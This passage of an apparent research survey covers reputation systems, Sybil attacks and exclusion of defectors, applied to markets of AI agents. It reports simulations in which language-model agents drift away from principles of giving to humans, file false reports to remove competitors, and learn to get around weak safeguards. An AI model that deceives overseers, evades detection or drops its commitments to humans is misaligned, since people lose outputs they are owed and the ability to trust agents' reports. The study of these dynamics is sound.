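The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a different rule in 1986. Agents start in good standing and lose it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing, so refusing a defector does no harm. Rules for assigning reputations are called social norms in this field. Four of them differ only in how they treat donors whose recipient has a bad reputation:

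| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Under all four, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". Simple standing and stern judging are among them. The other six also take into account the donor's own previous reputation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that the eight share:

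- Good agents help one another and keep their good reputations.
- An agent that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good agent can refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad agent can become good again by helping a good recipient.

Glynatsi and colleagues also derived when following a norm is an agent's best choice. Under simple standing and stern judging, having a good reputation instead of a bad one is worth exactly b, the help that an agent would otherwise miss the next time it is a recipient. Suppose that a share μ of reputations are assigned wrongly. Helping a good recipient then earns a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and refusing earns one with probability μ. Helping pays if the difference, multiplied by b, exceeds the cost:

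(1 − 2μ)b > c

With b = 5 and c = 1, the norms remain stable as long as fewer than 40% of assignments are wrong. The same reasoning shows that image scoring lets defectors receive help without giving any. Helping a bad recipient improves a donor's reputation as much as helping a good one, so a self-interested agent should help defectors too.

### When agents disagree about reputations

The calculation by Glynatsi and colleagues assumes that everyone holds the same opinion of each agent, even when that opinion is wrong. Nowak and Sigmund had already warned that norms based on standing are vulnerable to errors in perception. An observer who sees an agent refuse to help may not know whether the recipient deserved help.

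Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, let each agent keep its own opinions. Most of the leading-eight strategies stopped being stable once agents made perception errors. Even where one of these strategies evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the study, adds that in most cases the previously successful strategies did not evolve.

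Under stern judging, one disagreement about an agent's reputation leads to others. Suppose that Ann thinks Carl is good and Bob thinks he is bad. When Dana helps Carl, Ann concludes that Dana is good and Bob concludes that she is bad. If each observer also misjudges 1% of actions, two observers who start in full agreement disagree about 25% of agents after 17 rounds, and the figure approaches 50% over time. At that level, a defector is as likely to have a good reputation as anyone else and keeps what others give up by helping, so defectors take over.

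Disagreement spreads less easily under norms that ignore the recipient's reputation, because two observers who see the same action then reach the same verdict. Another possible remedy is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a running score, so that one mistaken observation is less likely to change how an agent is treated. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* supports this approach. A shared registry would also help, because agents that consult the same record agree even when the record is wrong. However, Kim and Murase (2025) note in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that gaps in reputation information, such as unobserved actions, can also undermine cooperation.

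### Returning under a new name

All of these models assume that each agent keeps the same identity. Nowak and Sigmund found that selection favours discriminators that are more willing to help strangers, provided discriminators are common enough. A known defector can exploit that willingness if it can take a new identity and pass as a stranger, a tactic known as whitewashing.

Suppose that a new name costs f and that a defector is exposed after n rounds on average. It earns b in each of those rounds, then buys another name, so its average payoff is b − f/n. A cooperator earns b − c. Whitewashing therefore pays if

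f < nc

If c is 1 and it takes 20 rounds to expose a defector, a name has to cost at least 20 to deter defection. If names are free, defectors take over just as they would with no reputation system.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a convention that works even when names are free. Newcomers "pay their dues" by helping established agents and accepting poor treatment in return. Suppose that probation lasts m rounds, during which a newcomer pays c and receives nothing. Each return then costs a defector mb in missed benefits, while n rounds of defection save it nc. Whitewashing stops paying if m is greater than nc/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the requirements are:

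| Rounds before a defector is exposed | Probation needed | Benefits an honest newcomer misses | Rounds an honest newcomer must stay to gain by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 round | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 rounds | 15 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 rounds | 25 | 7 |
| 100 | 21 rounds | 105 | 27 |

Honest newcomers can thus enter a market more easily when defectors are exposed faster. Slow exposure keeps out those that need only a few deals, and these may include many AI agents created for a single task.

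Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than paying dues. An entry fee would let established agents trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also proposed free pseudonyms that cannot be replaced. A trusted body would issue each person only one per market, using encryption to hide who owned it.

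Probation doesn't deter cheating on unusually large deals. A defector that replaces a ruined name misses 25 in benefits during five rounds of probation, so even an agent with a perfect record gains by cheating on a single deal if doing so brings it more than 25. An operator could limit the size of an agent's deals according to how much the agent would lose by starting again under a new name.

Defectors who can take new names can also persist as a minority if customers adjust how readily they trust newcomers. Suppose a customer gains 1 from an honest newcomer and loses 20 to a dishonest one. Customers then benefit on average from dealing with newcomers as long as fewer than one in 21, or 4.8%, are defectors. If they trust newcomers when the share of defectors is below that level and avoid them when it is above, the share could settle at 4.8% or cycle around it, as in the inspection game.

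### One operator with many names

An operator can also use many false identities at once, now known as Sybils after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, a system can't reliably prevent one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources and coordination. For example, if a system asks every identity to solve a difficult puzzle at the same moment, an operator with 50 times the computing power of an ordinary participant could still maintain about 50 identities.

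Sybils are especially damaging where reputation is an average of reviews. If ten cheated customers leave bad reviews and the seller's 90 other identities leave good ones, 90% of its reviews are positive.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed *The EigenTrust Algorithm* to make such praise less effective on file-sharing networks. Each participant subtracts its bad experiences with a partner from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1. A participant's overall trust is the sum of what everyone gives it, weighted by how trusted each giver is. If C holds the trust that each participant gives to each other one, the overall scores t satisfy

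t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here p is a list of participants trusted from the start, and a is the share of trust that always returns to them. The algorithm begins with a rough guess for t and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

A simple case shows why the second term matters. Suppose that a group of Sybils trust only one another, while honest participants mistakenly give them a share e of their trust. None of the Sybils is on the initial list. Their total share of trust, s, satisfies s = (1 − a)(s + e(1 − s)), which gives

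s = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

If a is 10% and honest participants give 1% of their trust to the Sybils, the Sybils end up with 8% of all trust. If honest participants give them 5%, they end up with 31%. The number of Sybils does not appear in the formula, so creating 10,000 instead of ten would not increase their total. But if a is zero and honest participants mistakenly give the Sybils any trust, the Sybils eventually end up with all of it across the system, because none flows back out.

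EigenTrust depends on someone choosing an initial list of honest participants. It also assumes that participants who provide good service give reliable ratings. A group could exploit this by serving most customers well to earn their trust, then recommending a defector.

### Proposals for identifying AI agents

An operator can give a software agent a new identity within seconds by copying the program and generating a new cryptographic key. The copy can keep everything the original learned about which customers to target. By contrast, a person who moves to another town to escape a bad reputation has to make new contacts.

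Conversely, an agent can keep its name while its behaviour changes. Its operator can replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions without changing its reputation record. A long history of honest deals is then evidence about the operator, but not necessarily about the program now using the name.

Several proposals would give agents lasting identities. sphelps's *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* surveys systems built on two World Wide Web Consortium standards, decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralized identifier lets an agent prove that it controls the key belonging to a name. Anyone can create more of these names, so they prevent impersonation but not whitewashing. A verifiable credential lets an issuer sign a statement about an agent, such as which company operates it. Credentials limit Sybils only if the issuer checks that the operator does not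 already have one.

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registries of agents' identities and reputations, has the same limitation. Operators can register as many agents as they are willing to pay transaction fees for and can transfer a registration to someone else, so a defector could buy a name with a good record. According to the proposal, Sybil attacks can also inflate reputations, and the standard leaves other services to decide which reviewers to trust. Non-transferable identities would make names harder to sell. A deposit that defectors forfeit would raise f, the cost of a new name, but deposits favour operators with more money.

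Other proposals tie agents to people. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest extending existing login standards so that an agent carries proof of which user authorised it. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose *Personhood Credentials*, which would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person at most one, much like the irreplaceable pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick described. If a market linked all of a person's agents to one such credential, creating more agents would not erase a bad record. People could still rent out or sell their credentials, or get one from each of several issuers if the market accepted them all.

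### Reputation among language models

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip makes self-interested language-model agents cooperate. The agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice. After each turn, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each of eight models played five games with gossip and five without.

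The share of donors that helped, when agents believed the game would continue indefinitely, was:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

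The last three results with gossip varied widely between games. When agents knew when the game would end, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip. Theory predicts this for self-interested players, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

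Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and sent no messages, and the others helped it less as reports accumulated. In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair, partly because they compared gossip with their own experience. Agents in these tests did not copy successful strategies, so they shunned defectors but did not eliminate them. Defectors also could not change their names, so the tests do not show whether gossip works against whitewashing.

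Agents also had to interpret the gossip the same way. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 and did not tell agents which was positive, cooperation fell sharply. Even after learning what the numbers meant, some models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gives language-model agents more control over whom they deal with. The agents form opinions of one another from their own dealings and from gossip, then decide which connections to keep. Cooperative agents formed clusters and exploitative ones became isolated. The agents also preferred to share positive gossip, which could slow the spread of warnings. Isolating exploitative agents is again different from eliminating them, and Zhu and colleagues point out that RepuNet included altruistic agents from the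 start. The study therefore does not show that reputation alone can start cooperation among self-interested agents.

Language models may also judge other agents' reputations. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient, and asked them to call the donor good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing to, but they disagreed when the recipient was bad. Most applied a mixture of image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. The gender and cultural background suggested by people's names influenced nearly all the models.

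Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that adopted a model's verdicts as their own. The agents could be discriminators, unconditional cooperators or defectors, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. With b five times c and shared reputations, donors helped 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. The norm used by Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation of those compared when reputations were shared, but almost none when agents kept private opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but was much less affected by the switch to private opinions.

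Telling the tested models to maximise cooperation shifted them toward image scoring, which sustains less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are shared, so the instruction did not reliably make them better judges. An operator choosing a model to judge disputes would therefore need to test its verdicts under the market's own system for sharing information.

Defectors never disappeared permanently in this simulation because agents switched to a random strategy 1% of the time. The cooperation figures are long-run averages, so they do not show whether defectors were a steady minority or came and went in cycles.

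In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can learn to cooperate in a population that already uses reputations. They placed one learning agent among others that followed fixed versions of simple standing or stern judging. The learning agent, which was not a language model, was trained by reinforcement learning solely to increase its own payoff. It chose how much to help each recipient and how to rate donors that dealt with it.

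Ordinary learning methods struggled because a donor's reward for helping arrives later and from someone else. Four of them produced agents that acted the same way in every situation, even where the best choice depended on the recipient's reputation. Lin and colleagues instead had the agent model how the others act and judge, using only public information. It could then calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reputation and therefore its future rewards. The agent learned to vary its help and its ratings with the circumstances, and earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation.

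The experiment shows that a self-interested agent can learn to behave well if the agents around it already reward good behaviour. But the agent also learns to rate others in whatever way benefits it most, and in a population with weaker norms those ratings might be false. The experiment does not test whether a minority of defectors can persist, because it excluded fixed defectors by design and no strategy could spread.

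## Refusing to deal with defectors, and the share at which this fails

In the donation game, an agent that refuses to help a defector keeps the payoff it would have lost by helping. In trade, both sides usually gain from a deal, so an agent gives up its own gain when it refuses a defector. Refusal works when defectors are rare, because they find almost no partners and the agents that refuse them lose hardly any trade. It fails once defectors are common, because they can deal with one another and the agents that refuse them run short of partners.

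### Shutting defectors out of a shared pot

Exclusion is easiest to sustain when the excluder gains from it. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) analyses groups of n agents that can each contribute c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. An excluder contributes and also shuts every defector out of the sharing, giving up some of its payoff for each one. But fewer agents then share the pot, so the excluder receives a larger portion.

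Suppose that groups have n = 5 members, each contribution is c = 1 and the pot is multiplied by r = 3. A lone excluder among four defectors receives triple its own contribution, so it earns 2 minus the cost of four exclusions, while the defectors earn nothing. Excluders can therefore spread from any starting share if each exclusion costs less than (r − 1)c/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here. If each exclusion costs 1, they take over only from a starting share above 50%.

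Fines do not have this advantage, because a lone agent that pays to fine defectors gets nothing back and so cannot spread among them. Cooperators that leave the punishing to others can also exploit those that punish, since punishing defectors benefits everyone (Henrich and Boyd, 2001).

Excluders also compete with cooperators that never exclude anyone, but occasional defectors help excluders, because an excluder never shares the pot with a defector, while cooperators in a group without excluders share it with any defectors present. If each exclusion lowers the excluder's payoff by 0.2 in the example, repeated arrivals of a few defectors push excluders toward 31% of the population, and a share of 4.5% is enough to stop rare defectors from spreading. Under fines, each arrival of defectors leaves fewer punishers, until defectors can take over.

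Sasaki and Uchida assume that detecting a defector lowers an excluder's payoff little or not at all. If monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs even when there are no defectors, cooperators replace them, just as they replace tit-for-tat players. *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) cites a comparison in which exclusion by individual members did better than pooled exclusion when excluding lowered the excluders' payoffs only slightly.

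### Chassang's farming game

In a shared pot, cooperators benefit one another. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents can keep one another generous toward humans, who give them nothing in return. The model is an economy in which AI agents run all the farms. Half of the farms grow barley, half grow hops, and they need both crops to make beer. Each period has three steps:

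- Planting: each farm chooses between two kinds of seed.
- Trading: each barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agree to trade, both make beer. If either refuses, neither does.
- Expansion: each farm gives a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in growth. Some farms die, and new ones replace them. The more a farm invests, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its principles.

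A cooperator in this game gives beer to humans, and a defector keeps all of it. A farm loses nothing by trading with a defector, so it has no selfish reason to refuse. A farm's fitness depends on how much beer it invests. If everyone trades and cooperators give away half, defectors invest twice as much as cooperators do. If each generation replaced every farm, defectors starting at 1% would be the majority after seven generations.

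Chassang contrasts this with the human groups in Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. People in those groups also lose something by punishing defectors, but punishment may spread because it makes the whole group more successful. A market of generous farms has less beer to invest than a market of selfish farms, so it lacks this advantage.

Farms can see each other's principles before they trade, however, so they can refuse to deal with defectors.

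### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Suppose every farm follows three rules. It gives beer to humans, it trades only with farms that follow the first rule, and it trades only with farms that follow the second. Nobody checks whether a partner follows the third, so a farm that drops it loses no trade and may gain some with partners it would otherwise have refused. Once enough farms have dropped the third rule, a farm can safely drop the second too. When nobody enforces the first rule, farms that stop giving beer to humans grow faster than the rest.

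Chassang proved that no chain of this kind is stable, however long, but the proof does not show how quickly a chain unravels. While every farm follows the rules, no farm has to refuse a partner, so a farm that drops the last rule does as well as the others. Such farms can become more common only by chance or mutation, like the Mice among Retaliators. Selection speeds up the unraveling only when some partners break the rules or farms can stop giving without losing trade.

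A market of defectors is stable because a rare farm that gives beer away invests less than its neighbours, and one that refuses to deal with defectors has almost nobody to trade with.

### A rule that covers itself

The chain fails because nobody enforces its last rule. Chassang fixes this by adding a rule to refuse any partner that does not follow all of the rules, including this one. Farms with this rule are called norm enforcers. If one of them drops any rule, the others stop trading with it. When norm enforcers are rare, they hardly ever meet one another, so they make little beer and die out.

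Suppose that a market contains only norm enforcers and defectors, that defectors make up a share y, and that each trade gives each farm 1 unit of beer. An enforcer meets an acceptable partner with probability 1 − y and invests 1 − s of the beer. A defector meets another defector with probability y and invests all of it. Their average investments are

enforcer: (1 − s)(1 − y)

defector: y

These are equal when

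y* = (1 − s)/(2 − s)

Defectors die out below this share and take over above it. The more the enforcers give away, the fewer defectors it takes to defeat them:

| Share of beer given to humans | Share of defectors above which they take over |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% |

Like simple reputation, exclusion therefore produces the threshold case rather than a stable minority of defectors. If enforcers give away half, they invest 0.475 on average when 5% of farms are defectors, and defectors invest 0.05. When 40% are defectors, enforcers invest 0.3 and defectors 0.4. Exclusion also wastes the most output when neither side has a large majority. At the threshold, where one-third of farms are defectors, 44% of meetings pair an enforcer with a defector and produce no beer.

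### How repeated mutation defeats the rule

Norm enforcers can repel a few defectors, but in a finite market where mutation never stops, enough defectors may eventually appear to cross the threshold. Chassang therefore also tested for stochastic stability, which depends on where a population spends its time as mutations become very rare. In this version, farms die one at a time, and enforcers turn into defectors as often as defectors turn into enforcers. In a market of N farms, the long-run share of enforcers approaches

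(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

The formula comes from comparing the fixation probability of a lone enforcer among defectors with that of a lone defector among enforcers. Dividing an enforcer's investment by a defector's at every possible mixture and multiplying the results gives the ratio of these probabilities. With k defectors, the quotient is (1 − s)(N − k)/k. As k goes from 1 to N − 1, N − k and k take the same values in opposite order, so they cancel in the product, leaving one factor of 1 − s for each of the N − 1 mixtures.

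With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, a lone defector has a 2.6% chance of taking over, and a lone enforcer has a 0.005% chance. In the long run, only 0.2% of farms are enforcers.

As in other threshold cases, a large market may never reach this long-run outcome. Among 100 farms, a lone defector has about a one in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over.

Frequent mutation is a more realistic threat. Suppose a very large market replaces 40% of its farms every round and enforcers give away half of their beer. Defectors then take over if more than about 4.3% of enforcers turn into defectors each round.

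### Enforcers that adapt to their own numbers

Norm enforcers do worst when they are in the minority, because they keep giving beer away and refusing to trade with most of their partners. Chassang proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which give beer away and refuse partners only when there are enough enforcers. They trade with everyone until their share of the market reaches a threshold, which must be at least half, and then trade only with one another. At a second threshold, they start giving beer to humans and gradually raise the amount to the full share s.

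The table compares the two kinds of enforcer, using thresholds from one of Chassang's calculations. Pragmatic enforcers become selective at 50%, start giving at 85% and give half their beer from 95%. Each cell shows an enforcer's average investment, then a defector's.

| Enforcers' share of the market | Norm enforcers and defectors | Pragmatic enforcers and defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 and 0.70 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
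| 60% | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.68 and 0.10 |

Pragmatic enforcers never invest less than defectors if they start giving only once they make up at least 1/(2 − s) of the market, which is two-thirds when s is one-half. At that point, defectors are too rare to benefit from the enforcers' generosity. Chassang proved that under these conditions, a market of any size with very rare mutations consists only of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. With ten farms and the thresholds in the table, this is true 99% of the time.

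The drawback of this protection is that pragmatic enforcers behave exactly like defectors when they make up less than half of the market, so humans get nothing and only chance can restore the enforcers' majority. The proof covers only two types, but when Chassang added unconditional altruists in a numerical calculation with 30 farms, pragmatic enforcers still lasted much better than norm enforcers.

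### Testing the rules with language models

Chassang then simulated the game with 100 farms for 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model made every decision, guided by a "constitution", a list of up to ten written principles. All farms in a run started with the same constitution. There were four versions, each of which Chassang ran ten times:

- Altruist: give at least half of the beer to humans.
- Altruistic enforcer: also reject partners that do not commit to giving at least 40%.
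- Norm enforcer: also reject partners that do not restrict whom they trade with, or do not require their own partners to do so.
- Pragmatic norm enforcer: give half if the partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. Apply all the trade restrictions if farms gave more than 40% on average in the previous round. If they gave less, accept any partner that gives something.

New farms replaced 40 of the 100 each round. There was also a 25% chance for each farm that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only that farm's experience in the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole list of principles, partly to record which seeds grew well, so practical knowledge could displace the principles about humans.

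| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because refused trades lowered production. Pragmatic enforcers lost about as many trades as norm enforcers, yet gave humans 25% more beer. Chassang also ran the simulation ten times per constitution with another model, Qwen3-8B, and found the same ranking, with humans' shares ranging from 16.9% to 34.4%. Pragmatic enforcers also ranked first in single runs with GPT-5-mini under each of two methods of rewriting principles, but in one of these, norm enforcers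 gave humans a smaller share than altruistic enforcers did.

Giving declined under every constitution. By rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions gave only about 6% of their beer on average. Pragmatic enforcers gave more than the other two kinds of enforcer throughout.

Few farms became completely selfish all at once. Their commitments weakened, acquired conditions or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans or required some sharing, so partial sharing survived. Farms also kept rejecting many trades even when there was little giving left to protect. It is unclear from the runs whether selection would have sustained the partial sharing. Mutation could also have sustained it, since language models learn about charity and business ethics in training and may reintroduce such principles on their own.

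The decline also doesn't measure only selection, because random rewrites remove principles too. If each rewrite picks one of ten slots at random, any given principle has a 2.5% chance of disappearing each round. These losses alone would erase half of all copies in 28 rounds, even if selfish farms had no advantage. Chassang chose high death and mutation rates to make the simulation cheaper.

The starting constitutions also differ in length and in how many of their principles mention humans. The altruist version has one such principle, the two stricter versions have two each, and the pragmatic version has three. A farm that starts with more than one may lose one and still have another instructing it to give, so part of the ranking could come from this repetition instead of from exclusion. Testing a constitution that states the duty to humans three times, with no trade restrictions, would separate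 the two effects.

### Conditions that exclusion depends on

The theory assumes that every farm can see its partner's true principles. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes details of the constitution for its Claude models, but that outsiders may find it hard to confirm that an agent applies it to every decision. Suppose that enforcers recognise a defector with probability q and trade with any that they miss. A rare defector then invests 1 − q on average, while enforcers invest 1 − s. Exclusion therefore repels rare defectors only if

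q > s

For refusal to work, enforcers that give away half of their beer must recognise more than half of the defectors they meet. The share of defectors at which refusal fails falls from 33% with perfect detection to 30% if enforcers recognise 90% of defectors and 11% if they recognise 60%.

Weak detection may even make defectors better at avoiding it. Chassang compares weak safeguards to antibiotic doses that select for resistant strains because they are too low to stop bacteria from growing. An agent that repeatedly meets such safeguards can learn to get around them, and its methods can spread to other agents through shared files or code.

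Exclusion also requires production to stay decentralised. Refusing to trade does not deter a farm that can make beer alone, or a group of defectors that can trade among themselves. Suppose that one operator owns both barley and hops farms and can arrange a share a of their trades within the group. While the group is small, its farms invest about a on average, so defectors spread if a is greater than 1 − s. If enforcers give away half, the operator needs to arrange just over half of the group's trades internally for defectors to spread. Chassang points out that a few companies supplying most of the language models would not necessarily cause this problem, because the agents that use the models could still trade independently.

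The calculations for pragmatic enforcers assume that enforcers mutate into defectors as often as defectors mutate into enforcers. Chassang calls this optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. In the example with ten farms, pragmatic enforcers have the market to themselves 99% of the time. That share falls to 90% if enforcers turn into defectors ten times as often as the reverse, and to 49% if they do so a hundred times as often.

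Chassang also suggests training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others and report it to humans or other agents. Defectors can abuse such a system. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competing language-model agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Any report permanently cut off its target's rewards. Half of the agents used a model with extra training on harmful material unrelated to the simulation, such as bad advice and insecure code.

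In simulated social media marketing and chatbot markets, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In a simulated fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing by one agent leaves less for the rest, so even a dishonest agent benefits from reporting it. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best system removed honest agents at half the rate of the simple one and caught the same proportion of dishonest agents.

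An agent can file a false report to remove a competitor without losing anything itself. Refusing to trade is harder to abuse in this way, because an agent that refuses an honest partner also loses the deal.

### Minorities that ignore their payoffs

The one-third threshold in the farming game assumes that defectors spread only if they invest more than enforcers. An operator could instead keep some farms selfish at its own expense and replace any that died. If these farms made up 25% of the market, enforcers would still do better than defectors, but this would reverse if just another 8% of farms turned selfish.

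Researchers call such a group a committed minority. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), the minority's members never update their opinions. Most work on committed minorities concerns conventions, such as which of several words to use for an object. Pairs of agents choose a word at the same time and score points if they choose the same one. Agents do best by matching their partners, so nobody gains by cheating.

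If every agent knew how common each word was, a committed minority could never change the convention, because the established word would remain the better choice. It can succeed when agents see only a few others. Suppose that each ordinary agent uses whichever of two words most of its last three partners used, and that everyone starts with the established word. If committed agents make up a share p and a share x of all agents currently use the new word, the share using it next will be

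p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³)

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the chance that at least two of three random partners used the new word. If p is below one-ninth (about 11%), the new word stops spreading while it is still in the minority. Above that, it replaces the old word completely.

Real thresholds vary much more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5% to 40%. It also describes an experiment that added bots to ten groups of people, in proportions from 15% to 35%, to promote a new name. A model calibrated to that experiment put the threshold at about 25%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) found that the threshold can be very small if people seldom change their views, and that it depends in a complex way on the size of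 the groups they interact in.

Among language-model agents, the threshold also depends on which word the minority is trying to replace. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that a committed minority needed more members to overturn a word that the agents already tended to favour. In populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the agents favoured one word so strongly that they abandoned the other without any committed minority.

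Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the threshold for every pair of words in a set, using simulated populations of four other models. The threshold could differ greatly depending on which word of the pair was being replaced. In one DeepSeek population, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%.

Because of these differences, a change that is hard to make directly can be easier in stages. Flint and colleagues found that moving a population to an intermediate convention first sometimes reduced the number of committed agents needed, or allowed a change that no committed group could achieve directly. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate convention required less total commitment than the direct change, but a safety test that checks only direct challenges could still overestimate how secure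 a convention is. Operators could also use intermediate conventions to move agents away from a harmful one.

We cannot infer from these thresholds how many defectors a market can withstand, because Flint and colleagues studied conventions with equal payoffs, and the payoffs of cooperation and defection usually differ.

A committed minority too small to change a convention can resemble the stable minority in the snowdrift game, but payoffs don't sustain it. In the example with three remembered partners, if 10% of agents are committed, the share using the new word settles at 17%. With the scoring that Flint and colleagues used, 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch, agents using the new word average −25 points and the others 75. If the committed agents started copying more successful ones, the new word would disappear.

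If an operator replaced half of the committed agents with ordinary ones, use of the new word would fall from 17% to 6% and stay there, whereas a stable minority would grow back after partial removal.

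## What plays the part of reproduction among AI agents

A yeast cell that grows well divides and passes its genes to its daughters, but an AI agent's earnings don't automatically produce more agents that behave like it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich start from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Most models of defectors in a market add two more conditions, that partners meet more or less at random and that agents vary independently. AI agents meet all five conditions to some extent, but often not in the form the models assume.

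### Variation and inheritance

Agents can follow different strategies because they run on different models, or because their operators gave the same model different instructions, tools or memories. Copying alone creates hardly any new strategies, since a copied file is normally identical to the original. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many are monolithic models that cannot generate it. This argument is weaker for agents than for models, since anyone who runs an agent can edit its instructions.

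Most mutations among AI agents are changes that a person or an agent makes on purpose, and they can come in bursts. In mutation-selection balance, a small, steady share of cooperators' copies become defectors. But a developer might produce no defectors for months, then turn every copy of a model into a defector with a single faulty update.

Inheritance is exact when an operator copies a model and its instructions, and partial when a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs (distillation). Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat deployment and distillation as ways for a family of models to reproduce. The main doubt is whether such families stay separate. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once. If a developer copies a dishonest agent's negotiating technique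 but not its dishonesty, the agent's success doesn't make dishonesty more common.

### Several kinds of copying

Behaviour can spread among AI agents in at least four ways. The speeds in the table are rough.

| How behaviour spreads | What the recipient gets | What determines which behaviour spreads | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users adopt an agent | The whole agent | What users notice and like | Days to months |
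| A developer trains on successful runs | Tendencies shown in those runs | The developer's way of scoring runs | Weeks to months |
| An agent revises its own prompt or memory | A written rule or lesson | The agent's view of what worked | Minutes to days |
| Agents read one another's messages | A single idea | Whether the reader finds it useful or persuasive | Seconds to hours |

The same strategy can have high fitness by one route of reproduction and low fitness by another. For example, an AI seller that takes payment and delivers nothing earns money for its operator, who may run more copies of it, but buyers who read its reviews avoid it. A developer that scores runs by customer satisfaction trains the behaviour away, except where customers fail to notice it. A message describing the trick can also reach agents that gain nothing from it.

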